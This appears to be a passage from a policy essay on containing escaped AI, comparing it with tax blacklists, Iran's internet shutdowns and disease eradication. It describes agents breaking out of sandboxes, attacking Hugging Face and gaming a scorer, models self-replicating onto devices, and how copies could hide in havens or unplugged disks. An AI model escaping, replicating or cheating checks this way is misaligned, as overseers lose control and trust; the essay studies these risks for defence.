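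The design depends on enough large economies taking part, and the largest, the United States, has negotiated an exception. It has its own minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits and objected to other countries taxing those profits too. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did so, then dropped it after the other G7 members agreed to a compromise. The wider group of countries accepted the compromise in January 2026. Other countries may no longer collect the top-up on profits that American-parented groups make outside their borders. These groups still have to pay any top-up charged by the country where they earn the profit.

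This gives havens with many American customers a reason to hold out again. If such a haven charges its own top-up tax, an American company there pays 15%. If it doesn't, the company faces only the American tax, which lets it offset low taxes in one country with high taxes in another. The minimum tax still works as designed for a German or Japanese company.

### Large states and the lists

The United States is also an exception in the exchange of bank data. It never joined the Common Reporting Standard. Under FATCA, many partner countries send it account balances, but it mostly sends back information on interest and dividends, and little about who owns or controls the companies that hold accounts. A foreigner can therefore hide savings there more easily than in several traditional havens. No group of countries has threatened to withhold 30% of payments to American banks, because the United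 States depends less on any one of them than they do on the American market.

FATF's lists have likewise included some fairly large economies, such as Turkey and Indonesia, but never a G7 country. Morse pointed out that even if only 1% of the money passing through the American financial system were criminal, the amount would be enormous. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and was due to publish it in December.

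Russia is on neither list, although Kirschenbaum and DeNardis called it the most conspicuous source of illicit money entering European banks in *The Financial Action Task Force Evaluation of Russia*. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine. But FATF decides by consensus, so a few objecting members can block a listing.

The European Commission had the same difficulty when it tried to draw up its own blacklist in 2019. It proposed 23 jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories, and the EU's member states rejected the proposal within a month (Zerden 2022, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*).

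*Do Things Fall Apart?* (2024) argues that FATF's listing is biased and disproportionately affects developing countries. Poor countries often do have weaker controls, which explains part of the imbalance, but not why the United States faces so little pressure to share bank data. That unequal treatment gives a listed government a good reason to resent the process and do the minimum required.

### Reducing a flow and reaching zero

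Financial pressure has achieved a lot on tax, where every reduction in losses counts. A country that recovers two thirds of its lost revenue can spend that money even if it never recovers the rest. But a polio campaign that clears two thirds of the infected districts still has to vaccinate children everywhere.

Displacement is also a bigger problem for eradication than for tax enforcement. When deposits left Switzerland for Singapore, the tax authorities were no worse off and could press Singapore next. A target that reproduces can spread again during the time it takes to press the next host state.

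The minimum tax can work without every country's consent because other countries can collect the tax that a holdout does not. The nearest equivalent for a disease is a buffer zone, which contains the disease without eradicating it.

Pressure through banks and markets also tends to be weakest against the last holdouts. A government that depends on foreign banks will probably give in early, so the governments that hold out are either too important to punish or already cut off. Foreign banks have little business left to withdraw from North Korea. Iran reported to FATF five times in 2024 and 2025, which suggests it still sees some value in getting off the black list, but it remains under countermeasures.

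## Cutting a territory's network links

Blacklists restrict a territory's access to money, but software spreads over network links. A government can cut its own country's links, and foreign companies can refuse to carry the country's traffic. Either step might keep software from spreading beyond a haven, but it could also make the haven harder to inspect.

### Who controls the connections

If every network in a country stops announcing which addresses it can deliver data to, the rest of the world has no route to the country. Egypt became unreachable this way in January 2011. A government that uses this method can't make exceptions for the people it wants to keep online.

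Governments can also interfere with the domain name system, which turns the names of websites into numerical addresses. Internet providers look up names for their customers, each country has a registry for its own domain, and 12 organisations run the root servers at the top of the system. Neither blocking a name nor seizing a domain stops software that already has the numerical address. Foreign governments have little influence over a country's domain. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, to revoke Russia's domains, and ICANN refused.

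Control is easiest where a country has few international gateways. Iran has two main ones, and the state-run Telecommunication Infrastructure Company carries most of the traffic, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026). The company can discard data at its gateway while leaving the routing announcements in place. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) explains that because the routes still exist, the authorities can let chosen people and sites through and block the rest. Ordinary censorship, by contrast, blocks only listed sites.

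*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) traces Iran's move to this method. During the 2019 shutdown, the share of the country's address blocks that networks announced to the world fell from 85% to 55%. In the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns it stayed between 80% and 88%, so anyone monitoring only the announcements would have seen almost no change.

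### Iran, Russia and North Korea

| Shutdown | Length | Foreign traffic left | What stayed connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, November 2019 | One to two weeks | About 5% | Some networks and domestic services |
| Iran, June 2025 | About a week | Varied, at times almost none | Domestic network |
| Iran, from 8 January 2026 | Almost three weeks | Near zero | A few approved users, some satellite terminals |
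| Iran, from 28 February 2026 | 88 days | Well under 1% | Domestic network, approved or paying users, some satellite terminals |
| Moscow, from 6 March 2026 | 19 days | No figure; only mobile internet was cut | Fixed lines, later some permitted sites |
| North Korea | Permanent | Very little at any time | Domestic network, a small approved group |

Sources differ on some dates and durations. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) puts the 2019 shutdown at roughly seven days, while Madory puts it at almost two weeks. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the second shutdown of 2026 from 1 March, but Cloudflare (2026), a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, saw Iranian traffic collapse on the morning of 28 February, just after American and Israeli air strikes began. When service started to return on 26 May, traffic peaked at 40% of the year's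 maximum.

The January shutdown cost Iran about $20.6 million a day in direct losses, according to an industry leader quoted in News' *Iran's internet shutdown causes daily losses of over $20 million* (2026). In April, an official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses at $30–40 million a day and indirect losses at $70–80 million, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*. The chamber represents businesses that wanted the internet back, but the telecommunications minister's estimate of direct losses was similar, at $35 million a day. At that rate, direct losses over 88 days come to about $3.1 billion.

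Iran has spent more than a decade trying to make shutdowns less disruptive. Its National Information Network keeps domestic services running on addresses that can't be reached from abroad. An official claimed in November 2026 that banking, taxi and messaging services stay fully operational without foreign links, according to Report's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026). However, Madory found long interruptions to the domestic network in January. During the spring shutdown, the authorities also sold "Internet Pro", which restored the access that business owners and academics had before. Madory worries that a government will use shutdowns more often as they become less disruptive, which seems likely.

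Russia has many more foreign connections than Iran, and many companies own them. Its "sovereign internet" law, in force since November 2019, therefore requires operators to install state-controlled filtering equipment in their own networks and lets the communications regulator take over routing in an emergency.

Russia has mostly shut down mobile internet, one region at a time. Central Moscow lost it on 6 March 2026. The Kremlin cited security, and Moscow businesses lost at least 3 billion roubles ($34.8 million) in the first five days, according to The Insider's *They destroyed all of Moscow’s competitive advantages*. A Ukrainian government body quoted in LB.ua's *ЦПД* (2026) said the outage lasted 19 days. 24 Канал's *Безстрокова ізоляція* counted restrictions in 62 regions, 58 of which used lists of permitted sites. Over 60% of Russian mobile sessions in the first half of 2026 were limited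 to such lists, according to CNews' *Вместо миллиарда сайтов доступны несколько десятков* (2026). CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026) reports that mobile traffic fell by 40% in some regions.

These restrictions made it hard to pay for parking in Moscow. They would do little to contain malicious software, because servers in data centres use fixed lines, and the bulletproof hosts stayed connected.

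Most North Koreans have never had internet access and can use only a domestic network. A small approved group reaches the internet through a single provider with about 1,000 IP addresses and links through China and Russia. Yet the American government blamed North Korea for WannaCry, a worm that reached about 150 countries in May 2017. The country's isolation did not contain its hackers, partly because a state can send them to work abroad.

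### What still gets through

Satellite links bypass the gateways. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, has worked in Iran since 2022 without a licence. In November 2025 a UN radio board urged Norway, which shares responsibility with the United States for Starlink's registration, to have the terminals in Iran disabled. The board has no power to enforce this, and the terminals still work.

Owning a Starlink terminal in Iran carries up to two years in prison, according to UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink* (2026). Philenews' *Ιράν* (2026) reports that the authorities jammed the signal in January 2026, and users lost about 30% of their data and up to 80% in some areas. The deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, still thinks Starlink could defeat future shutdowns and said the government might have to cut the electricity in the next crisis, according to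 Gulf News' *Iran official says Starlink could cripple Tehran’s internet-control playbook* (2026).

Analysts told The National that smuggled terminals are unlikely to restore access for a whole country (*Iranians reach 120 days without internet as blackout continues*, 2026). But a program trying to leave the country needs only one working link. A shutdown that cuts off 90 million people could therefore still fail to contain the program, and traffic volume is a poor guide to whether it has failed.

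Bitcoin gives a rough idea of how much can still get through when a territory loses almost all its internet traffic. During Iran's spring shutdown, a measure of Bitcoin activity there rose from about 20% of normal to more than 75%, while traffic stayed below 1%, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). Bitcoin transactions are tiny, so many can fit through a connection that is useless for most other purposes. The data do not show whether ordinary households could reach their wallets.

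### A cut as quarantine

Iran said it shut down its internet in June 2025, during a war with Israel, to defend against cyberattacks and drone strikes. Cutting a country's links can also keep a malicious program from spreading abroad. Suppose such a program starts on one machine in a country, and the number of infected machines doubles every day. Each infected machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of sending a copy abroad, and each exported copy has a 1 in 3 chance of taking hold, as in the simple branching model with R = 1.5.

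| Day of the cut | Infected machines in the country | Chance that the program has already taken hold abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 29% |
| 14 | 16,384 | Over 99% |

A complete cut after one week would probably contain the program, but after two weeks it would almost certainly be too late. A late cut is still worthwhile if R is below 1 in the countries that copies reach.

An incomplete cut mostly delays the program's spread out of the country. If 1% of the copies still get out, the number leaving each day returns to its level before the cut once the number of infected machines has doubled between six and seven more times. That takes about a week here, and the delay helps only if somebody inside the country is removing the program.

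Some programs spread faster than a government can cut a territory's network links. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Iran took more than two hours to stop its traffic in January 2026, even though it already had the equipment and the authority.

### A cut as haven

Suppose that on 27 February 2026 investigators outside Iran were counting infected Iranian machines through an internet address they controlled, and saw 10,000. If the machines' connections fell in proportion to the country's traffic, the count would have dropped below 100 the next day without anyone repairing a machine. The program could have kept spreading over the domestic network for 88 days. Most infected machines could not have downloaded security fixes from abroad, and investigators could not have contacted them. When the links returned,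 Iran might have had far more than 10,000 infected machines that could spread the program abroad.

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka had a similar problem with real data. Internet-wide scans detected about 935,000 Iranian machines in early January but only about 10,000 in late March, and the domestic network was invisible from outside the whole time.

Scans were also misleading after the links came back. They showed about 3.3 million machines, 3.6 times the normal number, but most of these did not exist. Equipment at Iran's gateway was replying for whole blocks of addresses, including some that no machine can use. An inspector who trusted the scans would have had millions of nonexistent machines to check.

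Whether a cut helps depends heavily on the host government. A willing government can disconnect the country, use the time to clean up, and then let outsiders check the result. An unwilling one can use the same cut to hide the target. Foreign companies that disconnect such a country lose whatever view they had into it, but they may still be right to do so if spread to other countries is the more urgent problem.

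### Stopping an AI that is already everywhere

Cutting off one country achieves little if the target has spread to many. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, assumes that an AI system outside human control has spread around the world, or probably will, and threatens imminent catastrophe. Vermeer looked only at technical measures that could work globally and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. He calls the analysis preliminary.

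One option is to shut down the internet worldwide. To do this through routing, the American government would have to control nearly all the large backbone networks at once, and most of these are probably outside the United States. It would also have to act quickly, and the AI would have to be unable to find other routes.

The domain name system seems easier to shut down, because nine of the 12 root server operators have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored copies of its records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names.

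Physical disconnection would be more robust but even less practical. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic.

Even a successful shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI, because its copies would still be on the machines. People would have to find and remove these copies without using the internet to coordinate. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, emergency services, military operations and the control systems of essential infrastructure.

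Vermeer's second option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. He estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. The plan depends on four assumptions:

- The pulse would damage enough equipment. This is very uncertain, since ordinary buildings weaken it and a windowless one with metal siding cuts its strength tenfold.
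- The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
- The damage would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back. The pulse could wreck power grids, while an AI with shielded machines or backups might recover.
- Other nuclear powers would not retaliate against what would look exactly like a first strike.

Vermeer doubts that all four could hold, and it is hard to disagree.

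The third option is to use other AI programs. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt for the AI's copies and delete them. The hunter is the only one of these tools aimed directly at eradication, and it could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power. But it would need to be capable enough to win and remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict. He considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative and could become a second problem.

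He concludes that none of the three is reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He is pessimistic about an internet shutdown partly because he assumes the United States acts alone. Iran cut off 90 million people in about two hours because its government controlled the gateways, so many governments acting together could probably do far more than one. But each would be tempted to keep some links open for its own essential services, as Iran did for favoured institutions and companies, and an AI might be able to use any of those links.

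## Where escaped AI could find a haven

Nobody has yet had to find and remove every copy of an escaped AI system. How hard that would be depends on what a copy needs to keep running and who could take those resources away.

### What a copy needs

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. To keep running and spread, a copy needs four things.

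| Input | Who controls it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone who has downloaded them if the developer published them | Guard the file before it leaks, but little afterwards |
| Computing hardware | Cloud companies, data centres and owners of ordinary computers | Switch off the machine or refuse the customer |
| Money | Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Freeze accounts and block payments |
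| Network access | Internet providers, their upstream providers and governments | Disconnect a machine or a territory |

An escaped AI needs no money if it runs on stolen machines or if a person pays its bills, but it always needs its weights. These are the hardest input to take back, because seizing a server removes only one copy of the file. A copy on an unplugged disk needs no money or connection and gives outsiders no sign that it exists. Like a laboratory's smallpox stock, it could restart the spread years later.

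The other inputs determine how fast copies can multiply. Suppose a copy earns $3,000 a month and pays $2,000 for its hardware. The remaining $1,000 pays for one new copy every two months. If authorities shut down each copy after a month on average, R is 0.5 and the population dies out. If copies last three months, R is 1.5. In a haven where they last a year, R is 6, about the same as for polio among people with no immunity. But if hardware cost twice as much, a copy could not cover its expenses anywhere it had to pay for hardware.

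### Who might shelter the copies

Even a government that hosts the copies unwillingly might find them useful. Russian intelligence services reportedly gave work to the hackers of Evil Corp, and an AI system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks without supervision would be worth more to a spy agency than a criminal gang would be. A government might also want to study a foreign company's best model instead of deleting it. Such a government would lose something valuable by removing every copy, so other states would have to compensate it.

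A state that bars inspectors would have much the same effect as a territory closed to them by fighting. Governments already exclude foreigners from military and intelligence sites, some of which have plenty of hardware suitable for running an escaped AI. Such a state may have removed every copy without outsiders being able to confirm it, just as China had eliminated smallpox long before a WHO team could check. Smallpox left scars on survivors that inspectors could look for, but a hidden file may leave nothing for them to find.

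An incapable host would remove the copies if it could find them. AI agents are programs in which a model carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, and even a large technology company can be slow to notice what they are doing on its servers. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents made 2,818 recorded attempts to get information from a mapping service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. One typical task was to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use.

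TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* reports that Swarmchasers, a group of independent researchers, traced the traffic to servers in Hong Kong belonging to Tencent, another Chinese company. Tencent then said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and had not intended this behaviour. Tencent was running the agents and could tighten its controls, so they had not escaped. But outsiders reported the problem first, and a government with few investigators would probably find it even harder to spot escaped copies on its territory.

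People who choose to run the copies are the equivalent of a refusing population. Some criminals already run AI agents that attack other people's computers. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google found a server where somebody had connected an attack program to several models, some running locally. The program compared versions of popular web software to find newly repaired flaws, then wrote and launched attacks without a person approving each step. A developer can close a criminal's account, but it cannot switch off a model running on the criminal's own machine.

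This criminal's models may not have escaped either, since many developers let anyone download their models' weights. But someone who wanted to keep an escaped system running, for profit or out of curiosity, could supply everything it needed in the same way.

### Ordinary machines in cooperating countries

Escaped copies might not need a government's protection. Bulletproof hosts kept many of their servers in the Netherlands. An AI system could likewise run on rented or stolen machines in a country whose police would want to remove it.

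Large thefts of computing power attract attention. In 2026 Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, handled several cases in which attackers broke into cloud accounts to use the victims' computing power and AI services. Help Net Security reports that the charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. One network of hijacked machines made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before the owner or the provider cancelled the stolen credentials. These cases support the view that owners will notice heavy use, but they provide little evidence about smaller thefts.

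Household devices are another possibility. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment with 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The researchers divided the weights of a 26-billion-parameter model among the boxes and ran it, according to UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026). *The AI That Refuses to Die*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, reports that the model produced only 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second. At that rate, 1,000 tokens, about a page and a half of text, would take 43 minutes.

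Criminals hijacked more than 1.3 million such boxes to form a botnet. Google recently dismantled the servers behind it, but the malicious software stayed on the boxes and could reinstall itself, according to ChannelNews' *Google-Certified Android TV Boxes Hit By Malware As AI Worm Threat Emerges*. In groups of 15, that many boxes could hold about 87,000 copies of Anthropic's test model. The copies would run very slowly, and even more slowly if the boxes in each group were in different homes. But removing them would mean reaching the owners of over a million cheap devices, most of whom would not know that anything was wrong.

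### Could authorities find them all?

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, judged in a November 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of machines running rogue AI. But it gave lower priority to a separate test threshold for this threat and concentrated on more general abilities, such as working autonomously and adapting, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. These judgements are compatible, because a rogue AI population can be hard to remove without being the most urgent danger, and a model would need the general abilities before it could sustain one. The analysis came before any of the 2026 incidents.

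The opposing argument is that a population big enough to do serious damage would be easy to detect, because thousands of copies would need a lot of hardware and produce a lot of traffic. They might earn money through crimes that police struggle to stop, but they would then have to spend it on computing power, and cloud companies can check their customers and refuse payment. On this view, authorities could limit the population by restricting its purchases of computing power.

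Suppose 100 copies of an escaped AI are running, and each has an independent 5% chance of being found in any month. Investigators would almost certainly learn that the population existed, since the chance of finding at least one copy in the first month is over 99%. But about 95 copies would remain after that month, and about 54 would still be running after a year even if none had multiplied. Investigators could find copies faster if each seized machine led them to others, as contact tracing led health workers to new smallpox cases. They would find fewer if some of the copies were in a haven, where the chance of finding them might be close to zero.

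The argument is therefore fairly convincing about limiting the population's size. Keeping the population small would prevent much of the harm, but defences would still have to continue. Payment checks also do nothing about copies on stolen machines or on computers that someone willingly provides.

### Testing whether models can copy themselves

The UK government's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks, to measure the separate skills an AI would need to replicate itself. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, copying a model onto new hardware and keeping it running there. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

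In a later report on seven models, UK AISI found that the best were consistently good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. It also cautioned that a model could pass every component and still fail at the whole process. A model with an independent 80% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 41% of the time.

These tests came before the strongest models of 2026, and more recent experiments have joined the stages together. In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that models could break into another computer, install a working copy of a model and have it repeat the process. Corsummit gives these success rates:

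| Model | Developer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 33% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | Alibaba | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-122B | Alibaba | 6% to 19% |

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, so their models were presumably installing some other model. The conditions were also favourable. Live in the Future points out that the researchers told the agents to replicate, gave them targets with flaws a competent administrator would have fixed, and made sure those targets had suitable hardware.

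Anthropic's October study included a replication test on eight simulated Android devices, which the researchers had made easy to enter. A Chinese model called GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 did the spreading while the devices received a smaller model, according to Banyan Hill. The test therefore did not show that the smaller model could make further copies by itself, which it would have to do for R to exceed 1. UA.News reports that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps but still made mistakes when combining them. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and computer worms have spread without human help for decades. The main difference is that a capable model might work out how to run on an unfamiliar device,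 where an ordinary worm would stop.

These experiments measure how well a model can make copies, but none measures how long the copies would survive once people were trying to remove them. They therefore cannot give a value for R outside the laboratory.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards and ran the models as agents in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. From 8 July, agents got out through an internal service for installing software. They then used credentials exposed online to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and copied four private code repositories.

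METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board during the tests, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their figures are approximate because they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

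Two companies could stop the agents. Hugging Face cut off their access to its systems on 13 July. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on 20 July and stopped the tests. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work using the research models mainly responsible and locked away their weights.

This incident did not test a haven, because the models were running in OpenAI's own research environment. The agents had planted a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new instructions every five seconds, but the models that wrote the instructions were still at OpenAI. Without those models, the program was ordinary malware. OpenAI did not need a foreign government's permission to enter a data centre, and nobody tried to protect the agents.

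The case does show that the power to stop a system is of little use until somebody notices the problem. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in an earlier test on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents reached the internet on 8 July, OpenAI took 12 days to begin containing them. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version of the research model that had been producing little traffic. If a company can miss a version of its own model on its own systems for six days, a search across thousands of other people's computers would probably miss some copies too.

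### Confirmed cases and forecasts

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into systems and breaking out of a test environment from full escape. AI agents have done the first two, but full escape was still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October 2026. By mid-November nobody had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining population of escaped AI.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity after agents running its models broke into outside organisations' systems. It found four incidents, all during security tests built by the same partner, and no others as serious. This is good evidence about what happened in the company's tests, but a copy of a model running on somebody else's computer would not appear in those transcripts.

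Some people suspected AI when technical failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and other large organisations in November. Investigations pointed to ordinary causes such as a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, and nobody reported evidence of malicious AI. The lack of confirmed cases is fairly strong evidence against a large population of escaped AIs, but weaker evidence against a small one, which could go unnoticed for some time.

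| Forecast | Expected date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small models can replicate across household devices | End of 2026 | Anthropic's extrapolation from recent improvements |
| A swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting botnet | March to September 2027 | The judgement of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026 |
| AI systems can attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision | 2028 to 2030 | Skills doubling every seven or eight months, as METR and the UK institute once estimated |

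The last row covers highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which would match skilled criminal groups and perhaps intelligence agencies. The dates would be earlier if progress were faster than those estimates, and later if the tests overstated what models can do on real networks.

All three forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do, but a capable system might still fail to survive. It would have to keep obtaining hardware and money while developers, cloud companies and governments tried to shut it down. The first highly autonomous systems would probably fail at this if their operators lost control of them. Later ones might succeed, and it could be hard to tell in advance when that had become possible.

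## How much agreement removing escaped AI would need

How much agreement it takes to remove an escaped AI depends on where its copies are. If they are all on the developer's own machines, the developer can act alone. If one is in a foreign army's data centre, that country's government has to consent.

### Four levels of coordination

The developer can remove an escaped AI on its own only if the weights have not left machines it owns or rents. OpenAI was in that position after the Hugging Face incident.

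Once copies are running on other companies' servers, the main cloud companies have to search for them. They can compare files with a digital fingerprint of the weights, but changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so they also need to look for unusual use of hardware. Chip suppliers can refuse to sell to a host that shelters copies, though the chips it already has will keep working. Agreement among these companies is enough to remove the AI if copies can run only on hardware the companies control.

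Governments would have to deal with copies in smaller data centres, universities and offices, since they can order searches and seize machines. The United States and China matter most because the leading developers and many of the big cloud companies are based there. A Chinese cloud company would be unlikely to shut down customers at an American developer's request without approval from Beijing, so even the companies' cooperation may depend on the two governments. Agreement between these governments and their partners is enough if the copies left in other countries can do little harm.

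If even a few copies are too dangerous to leave running, every state with enough hardware to run one has to take part.

| Who must agree | What they do | How fast | What one refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Stops the copies, cancels their credentials and locks away the weights | Hours, before the weights leave | Everything, unless a government forces it to act |
| The main cloud companies and chip suppliers | Search servers, close accounts and stop supplying hosts that shelter copies | Days, before the copies move | The refuser's servers become a refuge for copies that other companies evict |
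| The United States, China and their partners | Order searches, seize machines and share what they find | Weeks | Each power may stop cooperating for fear that the other is keeping copies |
| Every state with enough hardware | Search their territory and let outsiders check | Months or years, if other countries can contain what is left | Other countries have to keep up their defences |

### A worked example

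Suppose that 1,000 copies have escaped, under these assumptions:

- Each copy needs a server with eight data-centre chips, and the copies already occupy all the hardware they can get.
- Wherever hardware becomes free and nobody guards it, they double in number every two months.
- Each copy does $1 million of harm a year, mainly through fraud.
- Everyone who takes part finds all the copies on the machines they control and keeps new ones out. This is optimistic.
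- Keeping them out costs $200 million a year worldwide.

| Who has joined so far | Copies removed at this step | Copies left | Remaining harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 400 | 600 | $600 million |
| The main cloud companies and chip suppliers | 350 | 250 | $250 million |
| The United States, China and their partners | 200 | 50 | $50 million |
| Every other state with enough hardware, except one | 40 | 10 | $10 million |
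| The last state | 10 | 0 | None |

A refusal at an earlier step leaves more copies running. If a cloud company hosting a fifth of the 350 copies refused to search, 70 would remain. If China had half of the 200 copies and refused, 100 would remain.

The last state denies having any copies. Its intelligence agency may be using them, or its officials may not know about them. Ten copies do only $10 million of harm a year, but other countries must also spend $200 million a year on defences. At a 3% discount rate, these costs have a combined present value of $7 billion, so the other countries could afford to pay a lot for the state's cooperation. As long as nobody could check the denial, most of that cost would remain even if it were true.

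One inspection would not settle the matter. Suppose other states think there is a 30% chance that the country has copies, and inspectors would find them 80% of the time if they were there. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 8%.

A second, independent search that found nothing would bring it below 2%. The country would therefore have to let inspectors in more than once, and they could still miss a file on an unplugged disk.

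### Which assumption matters most

In the example, if governments would tolerate up to $100 million of harm a year, agreement between the United States, China and their partners would be enough. Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers.

| Change | Smallest group that is enough |
|---|---|
| None | The United States, China and their partners |
| A copy needs 800 chips in one place | The developer and the main cloud companies |
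| A copy runs on one home computer | None |
| Copies double every day | The same as with no change, if it can act in time |
| Each copy has a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 trillion disaster | Every state with enough hardware |

How much agreement is needed depends most on how much hardware each copy needs. The last state's ten copies use 80 chips, so it could not run even one copy that needed 800. But if a copy could run on a home computer, even the consent of every government would not be enough, because searchers would have to reach hundreds of millions of households. The hardware needed for a given level of ability has tended to fall as methods improve, so the group that has to agree will probably grow.

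The second factor is how much harm a small remnant can do. At a 1% annual risk per copy, ten copies would have almost a 10% chance of causing a disaster within a year, an expected loss of nearly $100 billion. Nobody could then tolerate the last state as a mere nuisance.

The speed of copying mainly changes how long people have to respond. If the defences lapsed, ten copies would take about 13 months to grow back to 1,000 when doubling every two months, but only a week when doubling every day. No government could negotiate a treaty in a week, so fast copying limits the response to whatever people have agreed beforehand. It can also make the problem too large for the developer to handle before its staff notice anything.

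### Is a coalition of suppliers enough?

The case for relying on cloud companies and chip suppliers is that they are few and can act quickly. They also don't have to find every copy, because if they keep copies from getting new hardware, R falls below 1 and the population shrinks. This is fairly convincing while a useful copy needs a data centre, but the coalition cannot do much about chips it does not make. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thinks Chinese chips are many years behind. If so, American suppliers will keep some of their influence for a while.

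If the aim is eradication, every state would have to agree to remove escaped AI, because a single surviving copy can start the spread again. A state that shelters a copy could also give it better hardware or train it further. Universal agreement is unlikely, however, because even small chances of refusal add up across many states.

An escaped AI's weights are a file, and no inspector can look at every disk in the world, so probably nobody could ever be certain of having removed the last copy. Others think removal would therefore fail whatever anyone agreed. But this uncertainty would make the suppliers' cooperation more important, because a file does nothing until someone runs it, and the suppliers could keep limiting the number of running copies.

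### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The worked example assumes that everyone knows an escaped AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise whose participants did not know this. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers in two-hour sessions that required no preparation.

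In the first turn, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese military action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for that help, so wrongly blaming China early on could destroy cooperation they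 would need later.

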